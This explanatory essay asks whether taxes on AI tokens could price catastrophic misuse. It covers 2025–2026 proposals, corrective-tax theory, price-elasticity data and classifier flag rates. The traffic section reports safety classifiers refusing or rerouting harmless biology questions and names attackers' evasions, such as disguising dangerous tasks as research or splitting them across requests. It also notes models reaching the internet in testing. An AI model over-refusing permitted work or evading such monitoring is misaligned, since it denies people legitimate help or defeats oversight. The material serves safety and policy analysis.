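# The concentration of AI misuse risk in rare queries, and what it means for taxes on AI use

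## Taxes on AI use and the claim that they miss the danger

A token tax is a tax on the use of artificial intelligence, charged on the tokens that AI models read and write. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, and AI companies use it to measure and bill usage. In 2025 and 2026, economists, members of the US Congress, a British think tank and several wealthy investors proposed such taxes. Most of them wanted to replace the income and payroll tax revenue that governments would lose if AI took over a large part of paid work.

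Whether such a tax could also make AI safer is a separate question. The gravest worry about users is catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon or disable a country's electricity supply. A token tax charges every use at the same rate, so if very few requests are dangerous, nearly all the money comes from people doing no harm, and someone planning an attack pays a few cents. The claim that the tax misses the danger is plausible, but it depends on several assumptions about AI use that could be wrong.

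### How companies bill for AI

Most people use a language model through a chat application, either free or for a flat subscription. Sherwood News put the usual subscription at $20 a month in an article about OpenAI's o1-pro model. Companies that build AI into their own products use an application programming interface (API). Their software sends the provider a request, known as an API call, and the model returns an answer. The provider charges per million tokens, with a higher price for output (the answer) than for input (the request).

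Prices vary widely by type of token. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in Google's Gemini 4 family, costs $1.50 per million input tokens, $7.50 per million output tokens and 7.5 cents per million tokens of cached input, which is text that the provider has kept from an earlier request, according to the price list reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens, if it applied to all three alike, would add less than 7 per cent to the price of output and multiply the price of cached input more than sevenfold. Across all models, American businesses were paying an effective 68 cents per million tokens by early September, down from $1.15 in March, according to figures from the corporate spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026).

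Subscribers don't pay per token. A token tax would affect them only through a higher subscription price or a tighter usage limit, and neither makes one question cost more than another.

A token is also not a fixed quantity of text, because each family of models splits text differently. David Friedman, replying to one of the proposals that The AI Daily Brief summarises, pointed out that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages ten to fifteen times as many. He also called tokens a very poor proxy for economic value, because a million of them might contain spam or expert legal analysis. Tokens have the same problem as a measure of harm.

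### Taxes that raise money and taxes that correct harm

Governments tax mainly to raise money. A law professor told Marquette Today (2025) that this is the first and most obvious function of tax, and that redistribution from rich to poor is the second. A good revenue tax falls on something people keep doing when it costs more, because otherwise the revenue disappears.

A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, serves another purpose by making users pay for harm they impose on others. Suppose each tonne a factory produces does $10 of damage to its neighbours. The owner has no reason to count that damage when deciding how much to make. A tax of $10 a tonne adds it to the owner's costs, so the owner stops making the tonnes that earn less than $10. This works whether or not the government gives the money to the neighbours, and even if the tax collects very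 little. The economists Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, include taxes on such harms among the standard lessons of their field, but caution that they can raise only limited revenue.

For a corrective tax to work, its rate has to match the harm. This is fairly easy with carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. It is harder with AI use, because a million tokens may be a translated novel or a long exchange about culturing a pathogen. A volume tax charges one rate on each token or API call, whatever its use. When harm differs between users, economists can still work out the best single rate, which is roughly the average harm weighted by how strongly each user responds to price, but that rate may still do a poor job of correcting the harm.

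### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Korinek and Lockwood analyse the token tax as part of public finance, for a stage at which labour's share of income has shrunk but humans are still the consumers. Taxes on consumption would then have to raise the revenue that taxes on wages raise now, and a token tax is one way to tax consumption. They would collect it through existing value-added or sales taxes and exempt businesses, since taxing the tokens that firms use in production would distort how firms produce. *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version, makes the same distinction between final services and productive investment. In a footnote to the full paper, they explain that they treat taxation as a way to raise revenue and leave aside its use against harms from AI, including existential risks. They do discuss taxes that steer inventors towards technology that complements workers,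 and they extend that reasoning to tokens, but the harm they consider there is lost wages rather than misuse.

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), AI researchers at Oxford, describe how a token tax might be collected. They define it as a surcharge on inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. To illustrate the method, they use a 10 per cent tax that adds 10 cents to a dollar of billed tokens, but they do not recommend that rate. They would set separate rates for families of models, exempt sales between businesses, and have cloud companies audit the token counts. They hope to reduce the dangers of fiscal crisis, falling living standards, the gradual disempowerment of citizens and global inequality. They call these economic risks and distinguish them from the "capability risks" on which they think AI safety research has spent most of its effort.

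Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the US House on 6 August. It is the first of these ideas to reach the House as a bill with a token tax in its title clause, but its low rates may be more important.

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates start at 2 per cent of the value of tokens or 3 per cent of revenue from AI services, whichever yields more. These rates apply while unemployment is at 5 per cent or less, and they increase as unemployment rises. Thomson Reuters adds that they are tied to the official unemployment figures of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The money would pay for public jobs in housing, infrastructure and care. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), gives one further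 aim, to cancel out the tax advantage that companies gain when they automate a job, but does not mention misuse of AI.

In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed on X a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, which he expected to raise about $10 billion a year, with revenue growing 30 to 100 times over a decade (Stocktwits, *Billionaire Mark Cuban Says Crypto's Biggest Players Now Want More Regulation*, 2026). At 50 cents per million, raising $10 billion would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year. Cuban wanted the money to pay down the federal debt (Benzinga, *Mark Cuban Said He Was 'Crucified' For Backing Crypto Regulation*), and he thought the tax would push companies to compute more efficiently and use less energy. Only commercial providers would pay. Digital Today reports that he would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices.

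In a report published by Britain's Institute for Public Policy Research, the Oxford professor Ben Ansell suggests a token tax "to directly trap a portion of the value created by AI models". The National, which quotes him, describes the tax as a way to fill gaps in government revenue and reports that it would probably need international co-operation, because the companies to audit are mostly American and Chinese. Bill Gates has called for a tax on tokens and robots, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his firm would pay 10 per cent. *California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI by the Token*, by Barrientos, reports that Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed a tax of a fraction of a cent per token to fund dividends for workers. At Ramp's average price, a token costs less than a ten-thousandth of a cent, so the fraction would have to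 be tiny.

These rates are far apart. On a million tokens priced at 68 cents, the House bill's opening rate would add about 1.4 cents, a 10 per cent surcharge would add 6.8 cents, and Cuban's ceiling would add about 50 cents, or nearly three quarters of the price.

None of the sponsors lists pricing catastrophic misuse among their aims. Ramzanali (2026) doesn't list it either in his summary of *34 Ways to Tax AI*. Besides raising revenue, he wants taxes to make companies pay their fair share, charge data centres for the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check power. According to a press survey excerpted on TaxProf Blog, a token tax would raise money and discourage AI use at least slightly. The survey discusses engineered diseases and nuclear war in a passage on public ownership of AI companies, where it suggests that regulation and supervision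 would do more about them.

The claim that token taxes miss the danger applies to anyone who counts safety as a further benefit of the tax, or who would set a higher rate to improve safety, but it does not refute these proposals on their own terms. Cuban's hope of saving energy is the closest any of them comes to a corrective aim, and a volume tax suits it fairly well because generating more tokens on the same equipment uses more electricity. The exemptions are sensible for revenue but look worse for safety. Someone who runs an open model at home pays nothing under Cuban's plan, and the House bill covers open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, only where a company deploys them to cut workforce costs.

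### An early objection

At least one earlier proposal was meant to improve safety. When GPT-4 was the leading model, Brian Slesinsky suggested a tax on API calls to discourage dangerous experiments with AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that everyday use brings many small benefits at relatively low marginal risk, and that the serious danger comes from training ever larger models, which a tax on calls would not address. He preferred a tax on training runs that rises faster than the computing power they use.

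He also expected a fixed charge per call to have bad side effects. Users would pack more into each call and favour the most powerful model available, since its answers are worth enough to cover the tax. The rate would have to be prohibitive to deter a dangerous project, because API fees are seldom such a project's main cost. A tax office would also struggle to collect from a program on a private computer, or to act in time against one that had escaped control.

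The point about packing more into each call mostly no longer applies, because the recent proposals tax tokens or their value. The central objection still holds, but it contrasts use with training, and his main concern was AI systems growing too capable or slipping out of control. For misuse by people, the relevant contrast is between harmful and harmless uses, and a tax on training would not separate a vaccine researcher from a poisoner either.

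### Three claims in one

The argument about misuse concerns expected harm, the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. A hypothetical service handles a billion queries of 1,000 tokens each. One query in a million is dangerous, and each dangerous query has a one in 20 million chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is therefore $500 per dangerous query, or $500,000 for all thousand of them. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would raise exactly $500,000, enough to cover the total expected harm. But the tax on each dangerous query would be only a twentieth of a cent, far below its expected harm of $500, because the charge is diluted across harmless use.

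The example builds in an assumption about numbers, another about length, and says nothing yet about how anyone behaves. Each needs its own evidence.

*Dangerous queries are rare.* Concentration is how much of the expected harm comes from a small share of queries, accounts or tokens. If every token of ordinary use did a little harm, a tax on volume would suit AI use much as a carbon tax suits carbon emissions. Counts of dangerous requests in real traffic are some evidence of how concentrated the risk is, although a request that looks dangerous may come from a student or a biosecurity researcher.

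*The harm from dangerous queries does not grow with their token count.* One short answer that removes the last obstacle to a weapon could do more harm than a year of conversation. However, an attacker who sets AI agents to work on a computer network may use millions of tokens, so the tax would rise with the scale of the attack. It might still be too low to deter the attacker, who would owe $50 for a hundred million tokens at Cuban's maximum rate of 50 cents per million.

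*People who send dangerous queries barely respond to price.* The price response is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by one per cent. A gang that expects a large ransom will not abandon the attempt over $50, and someone bent on mass murder is unlikely to compare token prices. A spammer who earns a tiny margin on each message might well stop if the price rose.

The argument can keep some of its force even if one of these parts is false. Suppose dangerous queries are rare but the people who send them respond to price like everyone else. A tax that cuts all use by a tenth then cuts dangerous use by a tenth as well. The remaining objection is that, in the invented service, the tax prevents about a million harmless queries for each dangerous one. If dangerous users ignore the price, the tax fails to deter them however common they are. If harm does rise with the number of tokens,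 the most harmful users at least pay the most tax.

### What to count, and which harm

How rare misuse is depends on whether it is measured as a share of accounts, sessions, queries or tokens. Suppose a service has a million accounts, each of which sends 1,000 queries over 100 sessions. A hundred of the accounts belong to attackers, and each attacker uses ten queries, spread over five sessions, for the attack itself. Each of those ten queries starts an agent run of a million tokens, while every other query takes 1,000 tokens.

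| Unit | Total on the service | Part used for attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Session | 100 million | 500 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Query | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Token | about 1 trillion | 1 billion | about 1 in 1,000 |

The same attacks look a thousand times rarer as a share of queries than as a share of tokens. The token share is the relevant measure for a volume tax because it determines how much of the tax attackers pay. The share of accounts is more useful to a provider deciding whom to ban. Individual queries can also be misleading, since an attacker may split a project into fifty questions that each look innocent. Only someone who reads the whole session, or the account's history, would see what they add up to.

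The choice between recorded and expected harm matters as much as the choice of unit. Incident records cover only harm that has already happened. If a disaster costing $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring each year, its expected harm is $1 billion a year, yet there is about a 99% chance that a decade of records will not include one. Estimates of expected harm can include such a disaster, but they rest on judgements about probability that nobody can check against a long run of cases. Harm may also be concentrated differently under the two measures. Most recorded harm could come from frauds and bad advice spread across ordinary accounts, while most expected harm comes from a few people who have not yet succeeded.

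## Theory: what one tax rate does when harm differs between users

The best single tax rate on tokens follows the same rule as the best single toll on a crowded road, where a lorry delays more people than a small car does. Diamond (1973) derived the rule for congested facilities in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*. The price should exceed the cost of providing the service by the average harm, weighted by how strongly each user's demand responds to price.

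### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a provider sells tokens at cost, and a government adds a tax of t dollars per million. Each user keeps buying until another million tokens would be worth less to them than the price plus the tax. If the government then raises the tax by one cent, everyone cuts back a little.

When a user gives up a million tokens, they lose something worth the price plus the tax, t, because that is the most they were willing to pay. The provider saves the production cost, which equals the price. Other people avoid the harm, h, that those tokens would have done. The price cancels out, so society gains h minus t. The extra tax that users pay on the tokens they still buy doesn't affect this total, because the government receives it.

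For a user whose h is higher than the tax, cutting back is a gain. For one whose h is lower, it is a loss. Write w for the amount that a user gives up in response to the extra cent. The total effect of the increase is then w × (h − t), added up over all users. While that total is positive, the tax is too low, and once it turns negative the tax is too high. The best rate is the one that makes it zero:

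t = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …)

Suppose one user does $3 of harm per million tokens and another does $1. If raising the tax by a cent makes both cut their use by the same amount, the best rate is $2 per million tokens. If the more harmful user cuts only one token for every three that the other cuts, the best rate is $1.50. If the more harmful user doesn't cut back at all, the best rate is $1, the same as if that user did not exist.

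A user's weight w is their price response, multiplied by the tokens they use and divided by the price they pay. When everyone has the same price response and pays the same price, the weights are proportional to token counts, and the best rate is total harm divided by total tokens.

Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, derive the underlying condition for a more general case, in which a government could tax every product separately. The government would then set each tax equal to that product's harm, which is the ordinary corrective tax. If it can choose only one rate, the condition reduces to Diamond's average.

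Diamond adds that the formula can fail when demand depends on more than price. Drivers, for example, also respond to traffic. A toll that reduces traffic may attract people who hate jams and don't mind paying. If those people also cause the most congestion, the best toll is lower than the one the formula gives. This matters less for catastrophic misuse, since few people consider the risk of an engineered pandemic when deciding how many tokens to buy.

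### A worked example

All the inputs below are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A "plot" is a serious attempt to cause mass harm with a model's help. An expected harm of $100 million could represent a one in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster.

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Tokens sold per year | 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) |
| Price before tax | $5 per million tokens |
| Number of plots per year | 100 |
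| Tokens used by each plot | 10 million |
| Expected harm of each plot | $100 million |
| Harm from all other use | none |
| Price response of harmless use | 1 |

The plots account for one token in ten million and for $10 billion of expected harm. That harm averages $1 per million tokens across all use. A tax at this rate collects $10 from each plot, which has an expected harm of $100 million.

The tax raises the price by a fifth, from $5 to $6 per million tokens. With a price response of 1 and straight-line demand, harmless users cut their use by a fifth, or 2 quadrillion tokens. The lost use was worth between $0 and $1 per million tokens more than it cost to provide. The average is 50 cents, so the loss comes to $1 billion.

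The benefit of the $1 tax depends on how strongly the plotters respond to it. If they respond as strongly as everyone else, expected harm falls by a fifth, which saves $2 billion. If they respond one-tenth as strongly, the tax saves only $0.2 billion and does more damage than good.

| Plotters' price response | Harm averted by a $1 tax | Cost in lost harmless use | Best rate per million tokens | Net gain at the best rate |
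|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 | $1 billion |
| 0.1 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | 10 cents | $10 million |
| 0 | nothing | $1 billion | zero | nothing |

The gain in the last column shrinks much faster than the response does. When plotters respond a tenth as much, the best tax rate is a tenth as high and each cent of tax averts a tenth as much harm, so the gain is a hundredth as large.

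The rate can also be too high. If demand is linear, a tax at twice the best rate has no net benefit, and any higher tax is worse than none. That limit is 20 cents per million tokens if plotters have a response of 0.1. Mark Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents would then avert $100 million of expected harm but cost $250 million in lost harmless use.

The best rate reaches zero in the last row only because the example assumes that all other use is harmless. If each million tokens of other use did 5 cents of harm, through spam or electricity use for instance, the best rate with unresponsive plotters would be 5 cents per million tokens. The plotters would not count toward the average, and the tax would correct for the harm done by people who do respond to it.

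### What counts as a response

The example assumes that expected harm falls in proportion to tokens, which overstates the tax's benefit. The h in Diamond's formula is the harm done by the tokens a user gives up, and a plotter would give up the least useful ones first. Someone who skips a fifth of their follow-up questions but still gets the one answer they needed is about as dangerous as before. The $2 billion saving is more plausible if one plotter in five abandons the attempt, but a $10 charge seems unlikely to have that effect.

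A plotter who moves from a taxed service to an untaxed open model appears in the tax records as someone who responded strongly to price, but poses the same danger as before. In the formula, h should therefore be zero for the tokens that plotter stops buying. The tax also doesn't deter attackers who use stolen API keys, because they don't pay the bill.

A fixed charge per token also has less effect on people who use expensive models. Suppose the plotters pay $25 per million tokens for a stronger model while everyone else still pays $5. The $1 tax then raises the plotters' price by 4 per cent rather than 20. Even with a price response of 1, they cut back by only 4 per cent, so the saving drops to $0.4 billion and the best rate falls to 20 cents. A tax on the value of tokens, like the one in the House bill, avoids this because it raises both prices by the same proportion.

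### How ordinary customers respond

The best evidence on how AI use responds to price comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models through one API. Its customers can compare prices side by side and switch models easily, so they probably respond to prices more than most AI users do.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how price affects sales by comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices. They tracked each company's daily token sales and controlled for lasting differences between hosts and for changes in each model's popularity. When a host raised its price for a model by 1 per cent, its sales of that model fell by 1.11 per cent. Without controlling for model quality, the estimated fall was only 0.55 per cent, because better models tend to be both more expensive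 and more popular.

A tax would raise every host's price at once, so customers couldn't avoid it by moving to another host. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues say the whole market responds substantially less than their estimate. They also warn that OpenRouter's software often picks the host, partly by price, so some of the response is automatic. But their estimate covers only the short run, and the long-run response could be larger because firms may take years to decide how much to build on AI.

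*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, compares a wider range of products. It uses 27 weeks of data on 53 models, up to February 2026. Companies hardly ever changed the price of an individual model, so Lisk grouped the models by provider and tier (flagship, balanced or value), which gave him 20 products whose average prices did change. The average price response was 0.78, assuming that the total market, including AI use outside OpenRouter, is twice the observed use. It rises to 1.10 if the total market is 1.5 times the observed use.

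Lisk's 0.78 is the response to a change in one product's price, but his model also implies a figure for a rise in all prices together. Multiplying his price coefficient, 0.21, by the half of the market that he places outside the platform gives about 0.1, so a 10 per cent rise in all prices would cut total use by about 1 per cent. This estimate is rough because it rests on an assumed market size and on price changes that partly reflect customers moving between models in the same group. But it supports Demirer and colleagues' view that the whole market responds much less to price than sales of any one product do.

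Lisk also found that customers rarely move between open and proprietary models. When one product's price rose by 1 per cent, use of a typical rival of the same type rose by about 0.13 per cent, and use of one of the other type rose by less than 0.01 per cent. An exemption for open models, which Cuban wants, might therefore draw fewer ordinary customers away from proprietary models than one would expect. These figures provide little evidence about plotters, who have other reasons to prefer a model that nobody monitors.

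Use changed much more after a sale in the summer of 2026. OpenAI cut the list price of Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by roughly 80 per cent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A temporary half-price offer brought the total discount for OpenRouter customers to 90 per cent for Luna and 60 per cent for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. These increases correspond to price responses of about 1.1 and 1.9.

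Most of that was switching, since about three quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from other companies' models. The two models had also launched less than three weeks before the sale, so their use would probably have grown anyway. Average daily use was 38 per cent higher in the six days after the half-price offer ended than during it. But use of Sol, the strongest model in the family, rose only 11 per cent while it stayed at full price, then jumped when it was discounted too. So the discounts clearly had an effect, but a tax on all models would have a much smaller one.

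*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a blog post by whoisnnamdi, uses regressions on OpenRouter data to estimate that a 1 per cent rise in price cuts use by almost exactly 1 per cent. Price explained only 18 per cent of the variation in use within a given model, so most of that variation has other causes.

Using these estimates in the worked example changes the calculated cost of the tax. The table below holds the plotters' response at 0.1, so a $1 tax averts $0.2 billion of expected harm in every row.

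| Price response of harmless use | Where the figure comes from | Cost of a $1 tax in lost harmless use | Best rate per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lisk's model, if all prices rise together | $0.1 billion | $1 |
| 0.78 | Lisk, one product's price | $0.8 billion | 13 cents |
| 1.11 | Demirer and colleagues, one host's price | $1.1 billion | 9 cents |
| 1.9 | OpenRouter, the sale of Terra | $1.9 billion | 5 cents |

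The best rate depends on how strongly plotters respond to price compared with everyone else. If users as a whole barely respond, a volume tax discourages little harmless use, and even a weak effect on plotters can justify it. In the top row, the $1 tax yields a net gain of $0.1 billion, although 98 per cent of the danger remains.

These studies cover customers as a whole, so none of them measures how plotters respond. OpenRouter's analysis of the sale also leaves out accounts the company had banned, which is where one would look for misuse.

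The assumed price of $5 is also far above the 68 cents that American businesses were paying on average by September. At 68 cents, a $1 tax would more than double the price. Straight-line demand can't describe a change that large, because it would put use below zero. If the price response instead stays at 1 at every price, harmless use falls by 60 per cent, at a cost of about $2.1 billion. The tax averts about $6 billion of expected harm if plotters respond as strongly as other users. If they respond a tenth as much, it averts $0.9 billion, and the best rate is between 11 and 12 cents, close to the 10 cents in the original example.

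Business spending may be a sign that the response is below one. Fortune reports that the top 1 per cent of spenders, who account for about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August, after months of falling prices. Token use may not have grown enough to make up for the lower prices. The cut could also reflect firms moving to cheaper models, which Fortune's figures also show.

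Any effect of a tax would also be hard to see against the market's growth. Weekly use in Lisk's data tripled in six months, from 3.2 trillion tokens to 9.9 trillion. At that pace, growth would take about five weeks to make up for a one-off fall of a fifth.

### What concentration changes

A weak price response among harmful users lowers the best single rate, but concentration of harm alone does not. If the same $10 billion of expected harm were spread evenly over every token, the average would still be $1 per million tokens. With a price response of 1 for everyone, the best rate would still be $1 and the net gain would still be $1 billion. The results would be the same if all $10 billion came from a single plot, because Diamond's formula depends only on the average harm when everyone responds equally.

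Concentration changes how much better another policy could do. If harm is spread evenly, a $1 tax charges every user exactly the harm they cause, and no other policy could gain more than the $1 billion this tax gains. If 100 plots cause all the harm, a measure that stopped them all and left everyone else alone would gain $10 billion. The tokens the plotters lost would be worth almost nothing by comparison, since they spend a total of $5,000 on them. The volume tax gains a tenth of the $10 billion if plotters respond like everyone else. If they respond a tenth as much, it gains at most $10 million a year, equivalent to stopping one plot every ten years.

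The $10 billion is an upper limit, because any real measure will miss some plots and get in the way of some legitimate work. Screening that stopped every plot would be worth having as long as the combined cost of running it and of mistaken refusals was less than $1 per million tokens, a fifth of the assumed price. If it stopped half of them, the limit would be 50 cents. These figures assume that someone can tell plots from other use. No filter could pick out a plot that looks exactly like vaccine research, even though the harm would be just as concentrated.

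Concentration may also lower the best tax rate indirectly. Buyers tend to care less about the price of something that makes up a tiny part of their costs, and the plotters in the example spend only $50 on tokens for each plot. A tax may therefore reduce the most concentrated dangers least, though nobody has measured this.

### Measuring how well a tax fits the harm

Jacobsen and colleagues offer a way to measure how much a government loses when the harm from each product depends on several facts but the tax can depend on only one. They plot each product's harm against that one fact and fit a straight line. The line gives the best available tax, and the gap between a product's harm and the line is the error in its tax.

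The waste from an error in the tax grows with the square of the error, because doubling the error doubles both the number of mistaken purchases or cutbacks and the average loss on each. Ordinary regression picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, so it also finds the tax with the least waste. Its R², a standard measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, then gives the share of the ideal tax's gain that the imperfect tax achieves. For American cars, where fuel-economy rules ignore how far each model will be driven over its lifetime, the estimated share is roughly a quarter to a third.

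The gain is measured relative to a uniform tax equal to the average harm. If the product is a million tokens, a volume tax is that uniform tax, so its measured gain is zero by definition, even when it is much better than no tax. The method becomes informative when the product is a query. The baseline is then a flat charge on every API call, and R² shows how much a government would gain by also charging for length.

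The answer depends heavily on how long harmless queries are. Among the billion queries in the previous section's table, the thousand attack queries each started a million-token agent run, while the rest took 1,000 tokens each. If all the attack queries are equally harmful, token count predicts harm perfectly (R² = 1), and a token tax could in principle charge attackers for the full harm.

But many honest users run agents too. Suppose one harmless query in a thousand also starts a million-token run. There are then about a million harmless long runs and a thousand dangerous ones, and R² falls to about 0.001, which in this simple case is roughly the share of long runs that are dangerous.

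When queries come in all lengths, R² is approximately pd², where p is the share of queries that are dangerous and d is how many standard deviations longer than average the dangerous ones are. If one query in a million is dangerous and d is three, R² is about nine in a million. If dangerous queries are shorter than average, the best line slopes downwards, and a tax that rises with length is worse than a flat charge per call.

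### Where the method breaks down

The result depends partly on Jacobsen and colleagues' assumption that the harm from each product stays the same whatever the tax. This is doubtful for queries, since the fifth answer about a pathogen may be harmful only because the user already has the first four.

They also assume that errors in the tax are unrelated to how strongly people respond to price. But plotters, whom a volume tax undercharges enormously, probably respond less to price than others do, which would violate this assumption. The paper's remedy is to weight each product in the regression by its response to price. If the tax can't vary at all, the weighted regression line is flat and equals Diamond's average.

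Switching between products can also bias R². If close substitutes tend to have similar errors, R² understates how well the imperfect tax does. This is likely among queries for the same plot, where one dangerous question can replace another and the tax undercharges both. If close substitutes tend to be similar in length, R² overstates how well the tax does. Both could be true of AI queries, so the overall bias is unclear.

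The method's most serious problem is that it treats demand as a straight line all the way from the actual tax to the ideal one. This is reasonable when the two taxes are fairly close, but in the worked example the ideal tax on a plot is $10 per token, two million times the ordinary price. On a straight line with a price response of 1, plotters stop buying once the tax reaches $5 per million tokens. A higher tax can't reduce their use any further, but the formula keeps counting gains as if use could fall below zero. It puts the loss from undertaxing the plots at $10 quadrillion, a million times their total expected harm.

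The error makes the volume tax look far worse than it is. Measured against no tax, the $1 tax would achieve one ten-millionth of the ideal gain according to the formula, but in the example it achieves a tenth when plotters respond like everyone else. R² is therefore better suited to harms that vary moderately between users, such as spam or bad advice, than to catastrophes. For catastrophes, it can still show whether token count helps to distinguish dangerous queries from harmless ones, but finding the size of the gain requires calculating directly how many plots a policy would stop.

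## Traffic data: how rare dangerous requests are

The worked example assumed that serious plots account for one token in ten million. The closest published figures are the rates at which AI companies' filters refuse requests or pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic also ran one large search of unfiltered conversations, after discovering that it had left a filter off for about 50,000 contractors.

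These filters are classifiers, small AI systems that check requests, answers or both and flag anything that seems to belong to a forbidden category. A flagged request may be dangerous, but the flag doesn't prove that the sender meant harm or that an answer would have helped them cause it.

### Refusals and fallbacks

In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons content on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This excludes requests that would have been refused without the classifiers, and the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic presented it as a measure of how often the system refused harmless questions, not as an estimate of misuse.

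*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later version that refuses 0.05 per cent of production traffic (real use of the live product). It runs classifiers that need little computation on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to ones that need more. The older figure of 0.38 is an increase in refusals, while the newer one is a rate, and Anthropic had set out to build a filter that made fewer mistakes. The drop is therefore no evidence that misuse became rarer between 2025 and 2026.

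Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards broader for Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model. At launch, they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions. They blocked almost all questions about biology, because Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. When the biology classifier fires, the system passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 5, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The classifier also fired on requests from people who wanted to understand a blood test or study for a biology exam.

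Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier on 7 August 2026. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests, but gives no rate before or after the change. The launch figure allows a rough ceiling. If biology caused every safeguard trigger at launch, and the share of sessions with a fallback fell in proportion to the number of fallbacks, fewer than 0.75 per cent of sessions would still contain a biology fallback.

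OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers monitor GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI gives no number for how much traffic this affects, only a forecast that it would be "a very small portion of traffic". It also warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag legitimate security work or work unrelated to security. Many of the checks applied to whole accounts at that stage, so they could reroute a user's harmless requests along with the suspicious ones. OpenAI planned to apply most of the checks to single requests later.

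| System | Date | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers | February 2025 | Added refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 2026 | Refusals in production traffic | 0.05 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch | 2026 | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered | Under 5 per cent |
| Fable 5's new biology classifier | August 2026 | Fall in biology fallbacks, in tests | About 85 per cent |
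| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | Traffic that OpenAI expected to reroute | "Very small portion" |

The gap between 5 per cent and 0.05 per cent is partly due to a difference in units. Suppose a filter fires on one request in 1,000, at random. In a session of 50 requests, it has almost a 5 per cent chance of firing at least once. The company could therefore truthfully report a rate of 0.1 per cent of requests or nearly 5 per cent of sessions.

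### Why a flag rate is not a misuse rate

False alarms push a flag rate above the true rate of misuse, by a wide margin in the case of Fable 5. In tests, Anthropic eliminated about six in seven of the model's biology fallbacks by changing its rules and retraining the classifier, even though the users had not become any safer.

Some of the remaining flags are hard for anyone to judge. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic calls such work dual-use because the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful ends. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so a university virologist may trigger these fallbacks far more often than a would-be poisoner.

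In a search of Anthropic's internal records, flags far outnumbered real cases. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training for signs that a model had reached the internet, and the scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 per cent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four security incidents that the company already knew about. Treating the 1.9 per cent as the rate of incidents would have overstated it by a factor of about 2.3 million. This ratio does not carry over to misuse, because the first scan looked for crude signs such as web addresses and none of the transcripts came from customers.

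When nearly all flags are false alarms, the flag rate is also a poor measure of trends in dangerous requests. If one request in a million is dangerous, doubling the number of dangerous requests raises a flag rate of 0.05 per cent by at most one part in 500. A small change in how people phrase homework questions could hide that increase.

Missed cases make the measured rate of dangerous requests too low. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Others spread the work over many requests that each seem harmless. This is one reason Anthropic wants to keep data on its most capable models for 30 days, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The company has seen attackers use compromised accounts or API keys against the customers who owned them. It caught several of these attacks only by looking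 across many requests over time, and a count of flagged requests would have shown little or nothing.

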